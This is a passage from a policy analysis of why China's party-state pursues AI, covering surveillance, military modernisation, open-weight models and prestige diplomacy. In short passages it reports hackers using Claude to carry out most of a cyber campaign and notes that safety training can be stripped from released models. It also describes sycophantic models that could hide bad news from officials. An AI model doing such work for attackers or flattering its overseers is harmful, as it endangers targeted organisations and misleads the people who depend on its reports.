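Many of the Xinjiang rules are simple enough to write in a spreadsheet, and face recognition runs on small, specialised models. Combining records depends largely on whether government departments share them, and they often don't. For instance, the Xinjiang app asked officers to note when a missing person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the platform was not connected to police systems in other provinces, which would have shown where the person was.

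More capable AI would help most with the work that now exhausts officials. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff for some 16 million people. At that ratio, China would need nearly 8 million. If AI agents could read reports, compare them with phone records and choose which cases deserved a visit, the state could closely watch far more people without hiring nearly that many staff.

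Domestic control gives the Party a strong reason to spread AI through the state but a much weaker one to race towards AGI. The police don't need to have the best models in the world, or to have them first. They can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers a year after its release. Censors may need newer models if the Party's opponents use the latest ones to write propaganda, but they have no use for a system that can do scientific research.

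AI also gives the Party reasons for caution. Chatbots that help censors can also produce forbidden opinions for the public, which is why regulators restrict what they may say. A database that combines all police information is also a tempting target for thieves. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people.

### Whether AI leaves rulers better informed

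Leaders can use AI to learn things that nobody would volunteer, such as whether an officer made the visit he reported. The Xinjiang app records officers' locations and scores their performance.

Officers who are scored on completing forms have a reason to complete them whether or not the information is true. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the platform wrongly labelled some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. Officers who cannot challenge an error are unlikely to report it, so the engineers may never learn of it.

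Training a model on official decisions creates a similar problem. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 percent of defendants. A program that always output "guilty" would match 99.7 percent of their verdicts without distinguishing the guilty from the innocent. If prosecutors then follow the model to avoid the paperwork, their decisions will appear to confirm its predictions.

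Language models also tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy, partly because developers train them on answers that people have rated highly. Ryan and colleagues warn that a sycophantic model used by prosecutors might overlook evidence that helps the defendant. A model that drafts reports for a provincial governor might similarly overlook bad news. There is little direct evidence on whether this already happens in China.

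AI's effect on what Beijing knows will depend partly on who controls it. Suppose that township, county, city and provincial officials each pass on half of the bad news they receive, so that only a sixteenth of it reaches the capital. The central government could recover much of the rest by using AI to read citizens' complaints directly. But if each office uses its own model to write more pleasing reports, or to delete complaints before anyone higher up sees them, Beijing may hear even less than it does now.

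In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 texts, apparently meant to train a language model to flag sensitive content. They included complaints about rural poverty and about local police who extorted money from business owners. The central leadership would probably want to know about both. A national monitoring network of the kind Fu Xiaoqiang proposed could bypass the local officials who hide such problems, but people who expect punishment for complaining would still keep quiet.

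## Military uses

Generals have as much trouble as governors getting honest reports from subordinates. The Chinese army has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have tested their plans in combat. Army planners hope AI will help inexperienced commanders decide faster and let China fight a stronger opponent on better terms. The army has been buying AI for years, which is better evidence of a motive than speeches. But most of what outsiders know concerns procurement requests, patents and parades rather than equipment in service, and Chinese military writers doubt that officers could trust AI in a war.

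### From tanks to networks to AI

Stokes (2024) described three stages of Chinese military modernisation in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Mechanization means equipping the military with modern tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization means linking them through networks, so that a ship can fire at a target an aircraft has spotted. Intelligentization means adding AI and related technologies. The military expects this to lead to intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

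Foreign events prompted much of this thinking. In 1991 Chinese officers saw Iraq's army, equipped much like their own, lose within weeks to American-led forces with satellites, guided bombs and good communications. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and some Chinese military writers concluded that a machine might also out-plan a general. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

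The army declared in 2020 that it had completed mechanization. Its leaders then told it to speed up all three stages together by 2027, the army's centenary, instead of finishing one before starting the next. Xi wants modernization basically complete by 2035 and a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

Chinese strategists hope to use AI for what they call "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). The phrase refers to a slower car, which has little chance of passing on a straight road but may get past at a bend. The United States has decades of experience with aircraft carriers, submarines and distant wars, which China would need a long time to match. If AI changes how armies win, some of that experience will count for less. Stokes thought this would be harder than the earlier stages, because China could copy or steal much of its older technology, but nobody has yet worked out how to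 fight an intelligentized war. The planners who built China's bomb faced less uncertainty, because other countries had already shown that it could be done.

### What AI is supposed to do in a war

Chinese strategists describe war between two modern forces as "systems confrontation". Each force depends on links between its sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies. An attacker who breaks those links may not need to destroy the ships and tanks. According to Stokes, likely targets in an American force include satellite and radio communications, computer networks and supply lines.

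A missile strike on an enemy ship requires six steps: detecting the ship, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to fire, hitting it and checking the damage. If each step works 90 percent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 53 percent of the time. If AI raises every step to 95 percent, the figure rises to 74 percent. But if the enemy jams the tracking radar and cuts that step's success rate to 30 percent, the sequence succeeds only 18 percent of the time, or 23 percent if AI has improved the other five steps. Disrupting one step can therefore outweigh improvements in the others, and China's military takes on this weakness as it connects its own weapons.

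Finding and recognising targets is among the more mature military uses of AI. Satellites, drones and radars collect more images than analysts can look at, and software can search them for ships or missile launchers. In 2024, Stokes thought the army probably already used basic AI for some of this work.

Chinese military writers have imagined a "command brain" that would help officers make decisions by combining reports, predicting the enemy's moves and proposing plans. Jamming can cut drones off from their operators, but a drone that can navigate and pick targets by itself can continue its mission. This would help in a war in the Taiwan Strait, where both sides would jam heavily. One person can also supervise many such drones.

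Uses in maintenance and supply attract less attention. Software can predict which engine parts will fail and where spares will be needed, much as it does for airlines. Stokes expected the army to adopt such tools relatively early and thought they could produce more military strength for the same money.

In cyber operations, AI can find software weaknesses and help exploit them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The Chinese government rejects accusations of this kind. If Anthropic was right, the hackers thought an American model was worth using even though China had capable models of its own.

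The army also plans what it calls "cognitive domain operations", which aim to change what enemy soldiers, leaders and civilians believe. Language models can write propaganda in the target's dialect and adapt it to each reader. Chen Yixin accuses foreigners of using these methods against China.

### Commanders who cannot judge the situation

The army's own newspapers have complained since about 2015 that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. These failings are known as the "five incapables" (五个不会). Another common complaint is "peace disease", the habits of an army that has stopped expecting to fight.

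Exercises have supported the criticism. In 2014 the army sent seven brigades to Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia, to fight a resident unit that played the enemy. Six of the seven lost. The organisers had deliberately made the exercise hard, and the army publicised the result, presumably because it wanted other officers to take the lesson seriously.

AI is attractive for training because an officer can practise against a simulated enemy every week, whereas moving a brigade to Inner Mongolia is slow and expensive. AI can also do some of the staff work. In July 2026 the army's newspaper reported that one unit's engineers had upgraded the algorithm of their "digital-intelligent staff officer" (数智参谋). Such articles are meant to encourage other units, so this one is weak evidence of how well the software works, but it does suggest that some units are building their own tools.

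A commander who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to judge a computer's advice about it. He could follow bad advice for lack of a better idea, or ignore good advice because he doesn't understand the reasons for it. Software would be most useful to officers who already know their job, and the army complains that it has too few of them.

### What the army has tried to buy

Stokes cites an early study by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, of 343 army equipment contracts for AI. The army wanted AI for vehicles, surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, training, command and target recognition. Using records from 2020, the study estimated that the army spent more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI, only about 1 percent of the official defence budget. Secret projects would raise the spending figure.

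In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024, in which China's army tells suppliers what it wants. The requests cover every domain of war and include systems to support commanders' decisions, tools to improve sensors, and algorithms to combine data from different sources. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*, a report on the same researchers' work, also lists drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence and tools for making deepfakes.

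A request shows that an office had a need and expected funding for it, but a contract award is better evidence because the army has chosen a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from the same two years, according to CSET. Daily Security Review's *China Is Blurring the Lines Between Civilian AI and Military Power* reports that 1,560 organisations in the study won at least one contract. That averages fewer than two notices per organisation, so many suppliers probably won only one contract.

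State conglomerates and their institutes still took most of the money, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US*. The conglomerates include China Electronics Technology Group, the rocket builder CASC and the arms maker Norinco. But companies from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, and universities and research institutes also won work.

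Published contract notices are an uneven sample because the army doesn't advertise its most secret projects and suppliers have reason to describe ordinary software as AI. Award notices also don't show whether the products worked. But thousands of contracts spread over so many suppliers are hard to explain as a display meant for foreign readers. They suggest that many separate parts of the army want AI and have budgets for it.

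### DeepSeek and other open-weight models in the army

Open-weight models are particularly useful to armies, which can run them on computers with no internet connection, train them further on secret documents, and keep using them if the developer objects or goes bankrupt.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and trained on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

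DeepSeek gave the Chinese military a better domestic model than it had before. Reuters found about a dozen army tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025 Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional team of planners. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the system can only be making a rough calculation for each. These figures measure speed, and a commander would also need to know whether the scenarios resemble a real war.

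Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed (Taipei Times, 2025), and a patent does not prove that a technology works. The best-documented uses are more ordinary. In March 2025, the hospital of the army's Central Theatre Command said it was using DeepSeek to suggest treatments to doctors.

### What the army has shown and what it fields

China held a large military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The Decoder reports that the tanks got less attention than the ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside crewed jets. In January 2026, state television showed a test in which it said one soldier supervised more than 200 drones.

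Spectators at a parade can see how big a drone is and perhaps what it carries, but not how much it can do without an operator. Stokes pointed out that drones vary widely in autonomy, from full remote control to choosing targets and firing without permission. In a filmed test, the organisers choose the weather, the opponent and which attempt to broadcast.

Years can pass between a weapon's public display and its regular use. The GJ-11, a stealth attack drone, first appeared in public at the military parade in October 2019. In November 2025, the air force released film of it flying alongside crewed fighters. The drone may have entered service earlier. Even after the film's release, outsiders could not tell how many of the drone's manoeuvres its own software had chosen.

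Stokes wrote in early 2024 that none of the army's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. The army has probably made progress since then. China fields many drones, and its units use some AI for planning, medicine and probably image analysis. But there is still little public evidence that they have weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, or that senior commanders depend on AI for important decisions.

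### How civilian progress reaches the army

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work and moving military technology into civilian use. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and began chairing a central commission to run it in 2017. Officials now use the phrase less, probably because the United States began sanctioning companies over it, but the army has kept buying from civilian suppliers.

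The army gains largely by sharing the cost of development with civilian users. Suppose that software for recognising objects costs 500 million yuan to develop. If only the army uses it, on 1,000 drones, the development cost is 500,000 yuan per drone. If carmakers, farms and delivery companies also use it, bringing the total to a million machines, the cost falls to 500 yuan per machine. The army also gets software that many customers have already tested, and the work of engineers who would not have joined a state arms factory.

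Drones are the clearest case of civilian technology with military uses. Chinese companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones, and their light shows use more than 10,000 at a time. Stokes thought the private sector's skill with swarms could move quickly into the army. Adapting it would take work, since drones in a light show follow planned routes and nobody tries to jam them. Stokes also thought that data and image recognition from domestic surveillance probably assist the army, though software that recognises faces would need new training to recognise a camouflaged missile launcher.

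Official talk of letting private firms compete for defence orders produced little for decades, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US for China's military-civil fusion plan*. In mid-2016 the government began publishing lists of sectors where it wanted private firms, but these firms still face red tape, corruption and possible American sanctions. A company with large sales abroad may decide that a small army contract is not worth the risk of sanctions.

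Civilian AI suppliers can also leak military data. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the American company Anthropic accused Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, of redirecting its users' queries to Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic said these queries included video surveillance data linked to the Chinese army. Its account calls for some caution because it competes with Moonshot and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI.

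Because of military-civil fusion, a civilian programme such as AI Plus can strengthen the army even if nobody designed it to do so. Spending on civilian AI is therefore poor evidence that leaders were thinking of war.

### Chen Yixin's algorithms and the diplomats' arms race

Chen's essay of September 2026 listed military change last among six dangers of AI. He wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely can "seize the initiative on the battlefield" (quoted in Chinese in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*). He cited the American and Israeli war with Iran earlier that year, in which he said AI had combined intelligence, helped with decisions, recognised targets and shaped opinion. He wrote that AI was moving from a "supporting part" to a "key role".

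Chen had cited the same war five months earlier in an April essay in *Qiushi*, saying it showed AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) concluded that the war was making Beijing more impatient for military AI. Chen runs a civilian ministry and does not decide what the army buys, but he made this argument in two prominent essays, citing a war that officers had just watched.

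The official English version is milder. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) says that algorithms increasingly help determine the accuracy of strikes and may influence battles, but it omits the line about seizing the initiative.

Chinese diplomats ask other countries for restraint. In a December 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called on governments not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and warned against an arms race. The day after Chen's essay appeared, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together, according to Infobae. He was responding to calls from American executives to hold China back.

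A government can sincerely fear an arms race and still try not to lose one. China has less to lose from a general limit on military AI while the United States is ahead, which gives its diplomats a reason to propose one. But they have been careful to define the weapons of concern narrowly. In 2018 China told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that these were weapons that were lethal, operated with no human control throughout, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn to go beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, and one with an off switch would fall outside the definition. In February 2026 China and the United States both declined to endorse a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain.

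### Why officers distrust it

Chinese experts have been frank about the army's problems with AI. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of CSET read 59 Chinese journal articles by defence specialists, published between 2016 and 2022. Many of these specialists thought the army lacked good data, reliable sensors, secure networks and adequate methods for testing AI. They also doubted that soldiers would trust systems whose reasoning nobody could explain.

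Data is the hardest of these to fix. The army has no data from fighting a modern war, and nobody has data from an amphibious invasion of Taiwan. Engineers can use exercises and simulations instead, but officers seeking promotion want to do well in exercises, which can skew the results, and simulations rely on their designers' guesses about how the enemy will behave. A model trained on both could make confident errors that would not show until fighting began. Stokes suggested that Russian data from Ukraine might help, although that war is mostly fought on land.

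Military AI is harder to test than civilian AI because the enemy is trying to make it fail. A face-recognition camera records roughly the same kind of faces every day. In contrast, a sensible opponent saves its best methods for war, so a targeting system will have to handle decoys, camouflage and jamming that its designers have never seen.

The army also has trouble obtaining chips. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022. The Taipei Times reports that patents filed as late as June 2025 show military-linked institutes using Nvidia hardware, and that tenders show them looking for more. Reuters could not tell whether the institutes had bought the chips before the ban. Shortages would hurt large simulations and the training of large models more than they would hurt drones, which run small models on less powerful chips.

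These problems could lead the army to hold back or to spend more on fixing them, and most of the specialists whom Bresnick read favored more spending. Some of what the army wants does not require advanced AI. Maintenance software does not need it, and a drone could not carry a model that large. Advanced AI matters more in cyber operations and weapons research, where a somewhat better model may help the army find a weakness or a design that the opponent has missed. Because an army has to be better than a particular opponent at a particular time, the military motive gives China more reason to stay near the frontier than domestic policing does.

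### Whether the Party would still command the gun

Mao said in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. Army units still have political commissars who share authority with their commanders, and Party committees make major decisions collectively. Commissars would have little chance to supervise software that chooses a target and fires within seconds. They could approve its rules in advance, but they would then need to understand what it would do in situations the rules did not cover.

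Autonomous weapons could also make the Party more secure. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Party imprisoned him. An autonomous weapon would not refuse such an order out of conscience or because it had relatives in the crowd. Stokes noted that Chinese leaders might trust programmable machines more than people.

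However, a coup would also need fewer people. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade or deceive many officers, but he might need only a few technicians if they controlled a large force of drones. Xi evidently does not take his generals' loyalty for granted. In January 2026, as Trivium China reported, he brought down the army's two most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining the system that gives Xi, as chairman, final authority over the military.

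For these reasons, Xi will probably want AI for reconnaissance, planning and supervising officers sooner than for independent decisions to attack. Stokes expected the leadership to be most reluctant over nuclear weapons, where it insists on tight political control. Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

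### Chinese military writing on escalation and loss of control

Soon after AlphaGo's victory, Chen Hanghui, an officer at the Chinese army's command college, wrote of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people can no longer think fast enough to keep up with combat between machines. An army that kept people in charge would then lose to one that did not. His argument implies that competition could push both sides to give up human control even if neither wanted to.

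Ryan Fedasiuk, then at CSET, surveyed Chinese journals in 2020 and found other writers who feared that AI would make leaders readier to use force, cause them to misread each other and lead to unintended escalation. For example, a drone commander may be willing to shoot down an unmanned aircraft when he would have spared a crewed one, and the other side may still treat the loss as an attack.

China's nuclear deterrent relies on mobile missiles and submarines that are meant to be hidden from an enemy. AI that combined data from many sensors might one day track them, and according to Stokes, Chinese experts fear that the United States could use it to destroy China's ability to strike back. That fear would give China a reason to support limits on AI, but also to build more missiles and better AI of its own. China has been expanding its nuclear arsenal.

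The army's newspaper has printed some of these doubts. In July 2025 it carried an article warning that humanoid robots in war could kill indiscriminately and expose the army to legal charges and moral condemnation. On 3 December 2026 an essay in the newspaper on how commanders should respond to algorithms argued that computers are better at calculation, recognising patterns and handling information. It said human wisdom remains irreplaceable in decisions about war because people understand complicated situations, make value judgements and bear the final responsibility.

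Most of this writing concerns mistakes, speed and responsibility. It seldom covers the danger described in the November 2026 *Qiushi* article, that an AI system could develop its own goals. Keeping a commander responsible is a good precaution against software that misidentifies a ship, but much less useful against a system that can mislead the commander. The writers usually recommend better training, testing and human supervision, and expect the army to keep adopting AI.

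### What the Chinese public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three not. In each group, AI advised a person, acted with a person in the loop, or acted alone.

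In every country, including China, people gave the least support to fully autonomous lethal force. Across the whole sample, support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and it fell as the machine was given more authority. The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI in general is beneficial. Support was also higher among people who favoured the use of military force and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, among those who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have.

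Chinese leaders appear to reason in the same way, though the survey did not include them. The Chinese public is also unusually hopeful about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. If the link between optimism and support holds within China, military AI should be fairly popular there as long as people stay in control of killing.

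Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their army to a stranger, and online surveys tend to reach richer, more urban people. Public opinion also constrains the Party less than it would an elected government. But if an autonomous weapon killed Chinese soldiers or civilians by mistake, the leadership would have to explain itself, and on this evidence it could not assume that the public had approved of such weapons beforehand.

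## International prestige and standing at home

Prestige depends on recognition by others, so a country cannot gain it in secret, whereas a secret weapon can still help an army. In the political scientist Barry O'Neill's definition, a country has prestige when people believe it has some admirable quality and believe that others think so too. Public events therefore matter a great deal. Specialists may know for months that a country's AI is good, but the country gains little prestige until millions of people notice and see that others have noticed too.

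The American moon landing of 1969 brought enormous prestige but no profit and little direct power. The three often come together, though, because an admired country can more easily attract customers, students and allies. China's leaders want recognition from both foreigners and their own citizens, and state media use foreign praise to impress readers at home.

### Humiliation and rejuvenation

In the Party's version of history, China led the world in technology for centuries, missed the industrial revolution and suffered a "century of humiliation" as a result. That century began with the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when Britain used steamships and guns to force China to open its ports, and ended with the Party's victory in 1949. Chinese schoolchildren are taught the lesson that "the backward get beaten" (落后就要挨打). The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about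 a third of the world's output in 1820 and only about 5 percent in 1950.

The Party taught the history of China's national humiliation more intensively after the protests of 1989. In its account, the Party ended the humiliation and must now complete the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". It has promised to do so by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. When incomes grow slowly, the Party can also offer national achievement in return for obedience.

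Xi has applied the story to science. In 2014 he told China's leading scientists about a map of the empire that Jesuit missionaries began for the emperor in 1708. The map was among the best in the world, but the court kept it locked away. The missionaries took their data home and published it. Xi said that for a long time Westerners knew China's geography better than the Chinese did.

The official history is incomplete. Qing officials bought modern technology, including German-built battleships, but Japan still destroyed or captured their northern fleet in 1894 and 1895. Poor organisation and finance contributed as much to the defeat as a lack of modern equipment. But leaders who believe the official history, or need the public to believe it, will see a late start in AI as a repeat of the mistake that ruined the country. They may worry more about falling behind than about an AI accident.

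### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago, and scholars there once counted it among the four arts an educated person should master. In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a Chinese 19-year-old who was then the world's top player.

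According to a leaked instruction, censors forbade Chinese websites to broadcast the Wuzhen games live. They gave no reason. They may have wanted to keep the public from seeing a Chinese champion lose to an American company's machine, or merely to deny publicity to Google, whose services China blocks.

Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that the 2016 match was a "Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending more on science. The State Council issued its 2017 AI plan two months after Ke's defeat. However, a 2015 government programme had already included AI, so the matches probably added urgency to a policy that officials had begun to make.

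ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was more embarrassing, because China had spent five years trying to lead in AI. OpenAI did not offer it in China, but people there got around the block and asked online why no Chinese company had made it first. In March 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, compared the problem to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi. Eleven days later Baidu presented its own chatbot with prerecorded demonstrations, and the company's shares fell by as much as 10 percent.

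### DeepSeek's R1 as a political event

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then went to the leadership's compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was hearing comments on his annual work report. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the other guests included bankers and a champion gymnast, but nobody else from a company that makes large language models. Officials had therefore invited Liang before R1 became famous, although ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* (2025) says the company had "flown under the radar" at home until then.

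R1 became a matter of national pride a week later, when Americans panicked. Defense One (2025) put the resulting fall in the value of AI companies at more than a trillion dollars, and Trump called the model a wake-up call. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and Destiny* describes Chinese users who took R1 as a sign that the nation's fortunes were turning, enjoyed the Americans' envy, and asked the model to cast their horoscopes. A commentary in Caixin Global (2025) said that DeepSeek had raised national confidence significantly but might have no immediate economic impact, which is what one would expect of a success that brings mainly prestige.

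State media quickly used DeepSeek's success in their messages to audiences at home and abroad. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, presented it to Chinese readers as the result of collective effort under state guidance, although no ministry had picked DeepSeek to lead. *China Daily* told foreign readers that it showed attempts to "contain China" were futile, but also quoted an economist who preferred to see it as a victory of open models over closed ones rather than of China over the United States.

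On 17 February Xi held a symposium for private entrepreneurs. A social media account of the state broadcaster confirmed that Liang attended (The Standard, *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*). Many businesspeople had distrusted the government since its campaign against technology and private tutoring companies in 2021. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* (2025) concluded that Xi hoped to use good news such as DeepSeek's to restore their confidence. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the campaign, most of which had stopped years before.

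China's leaders were seemingly surprised by R1 and newly confident after it, and this change of mood also affected regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute. Some people in China thought the celebrations went too far. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, warned that excessive nationalism would hurt China in the harder competition ahead and that the United States still led (Cai 2025, *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn’t over*). MERICS worried instead that stronger state intervention could hamper the kind of private enterprise that had produced R1 (*DeepSeek + US China policy under Trump + Real estate*). Official attention continued, and in January 2026 the head of MiniMax became the second founder of a large-model company to attend the premier's annual symposium (Geopolitechs, *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second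 AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*).

### Xi in Shanghai

Shanghai has hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference every year since 2018. Xi first attended in person on 17 July 2026 (Ma 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, hours before he spoke, and that its abilities surprised many in Silicon Valley (*China’s Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*, carried by the Hindustan Times).

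DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". An employee at Moonshot's stand told Samm Sacks, one of the contributors, that this was "the next DeepSeek moment". But nobody has shown that officials chose the date, and a company that wanted attention would have picked that morning without being told.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the published text of his speech, Xi (2026) compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which he said had each enabled a "giant leap" in development. He asked countries to share open-source technology, keep AI under human control, protect the variety of civilisations and agree on common rules. He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI". With this phrase, he extended China's story about itself to poorer countries, which would be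 the ones to miss this revolution, and presented China as the country that helps them catch up. He criticised those who overstretch national security, a clear reference to the United States and its export controls.

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, joint AI centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training amounts to fewer than eight places a year for each of some 130 developing countries, which might help a small ministry but would hardly be enough to create an AI industry. The warning system could be more valuable to countries where storms kill people, and they would know that China had provided it.

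The published results of the conference include many figures that show recognition. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) lists representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, 432 foreign speakers, and 11 winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award or the Fields Medal. A Xinhua account in China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, told Chinese readers that the eyes of the world were on Shanghai at a historic moment and that the guests stood to applaud as Xi came in. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), a press release for foreigners, makes much the same claim about the world's attention in its title.

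### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed a new international body for AI in July 2025. The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to set it up. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai and meant to promote cooperation and global governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

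Twenty-nine countries signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization when it was formed, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the popular technology site Supercar Blondie. Ten are African, and the larger signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. No member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies signed, and neither did India. Eight more countries, including Iran, Viet Nam and Georgia, joined at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, when China became the first country to ratify the agreement, Xinhua counted 38 founding members.

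These signatures are weaker evidence of admiration for Chinese AI than they seem. JURIST's *China establishes international mediation organization for alternative dispute resolution* reports that China and 32 other countries founded an organisation in Hong Kong in May 2025 to mediate international disputes. China can evidently gather about thirty governments for a new body on a subject other than AI. Many of these governments depend on Chinese trade and loans, and joining commits them to little.

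Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes that China's earlier attempts to build organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they had no part in writing, but she wants to see a broader membership before she believes in it. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, told the *Journal* that the organisation was so far more rhetoric than substance, and that governing AI's global risks would need both China and the United States.

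### What open-weight models win and what they cost

Foreign companies value open-weight models for much the same reasons as armies do. Companies can adapt a model to their own language and keep their data away from both American and Chinese suppliers. Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used models from Meta and Google, built a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones, with about 17 percent of a year's downloads compared with about 16 percent. Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems make many of the downloads.

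Such models can also give China lasting influence, because engineers who learn to use them and build products around them tend to choose later versions. Schaefer sees a rare chance for China to make the world dependent on its "stack", the combination of models, software and eventually chips that an AI product needs. Some of the political limits that Chinese developers put on their models' answers also remain when the models are used abroad.

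This dependence has limits. A Chinese developer cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded, whereas an American company that sells access online can cut a customer off. Users can also change a downloaded model. A month after R1 came out, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions China censors.

Releasing an open model immediately costs its developer income, since anyone may offer the same model to paying customers. GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China’s AI ambitions* expected that open models could win China an important place in global AI but would make it harder to earn money directly from the technology. The developer also gives up control, which matters more as models become more capable. If a released model turns out to help people break into computers or make weapons, its developer cannot recall it, and skilled users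 can remove its safety training. Foreign armies and spies can also download it.

Schaefer reads Xi's speech as a sign that China isn't ready to give up open models, despite these pressures. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the same collection, mentions press reports that some restrictions may be coming. She cannot tell whether officials fear that the models will misbehave or that Chinese technology will leak abroad.

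Chinese companies largely chose to release open weights for their own business reasons, and the state later found a diplomatic use for the practice. They were publishing models before Xi endorsed it. Releasing a model helps a little-known developer gain users and recruits, and a developer short of chips benefits when foreigners run the model on their own chips.

### How foreigners and Chinese citizens see it

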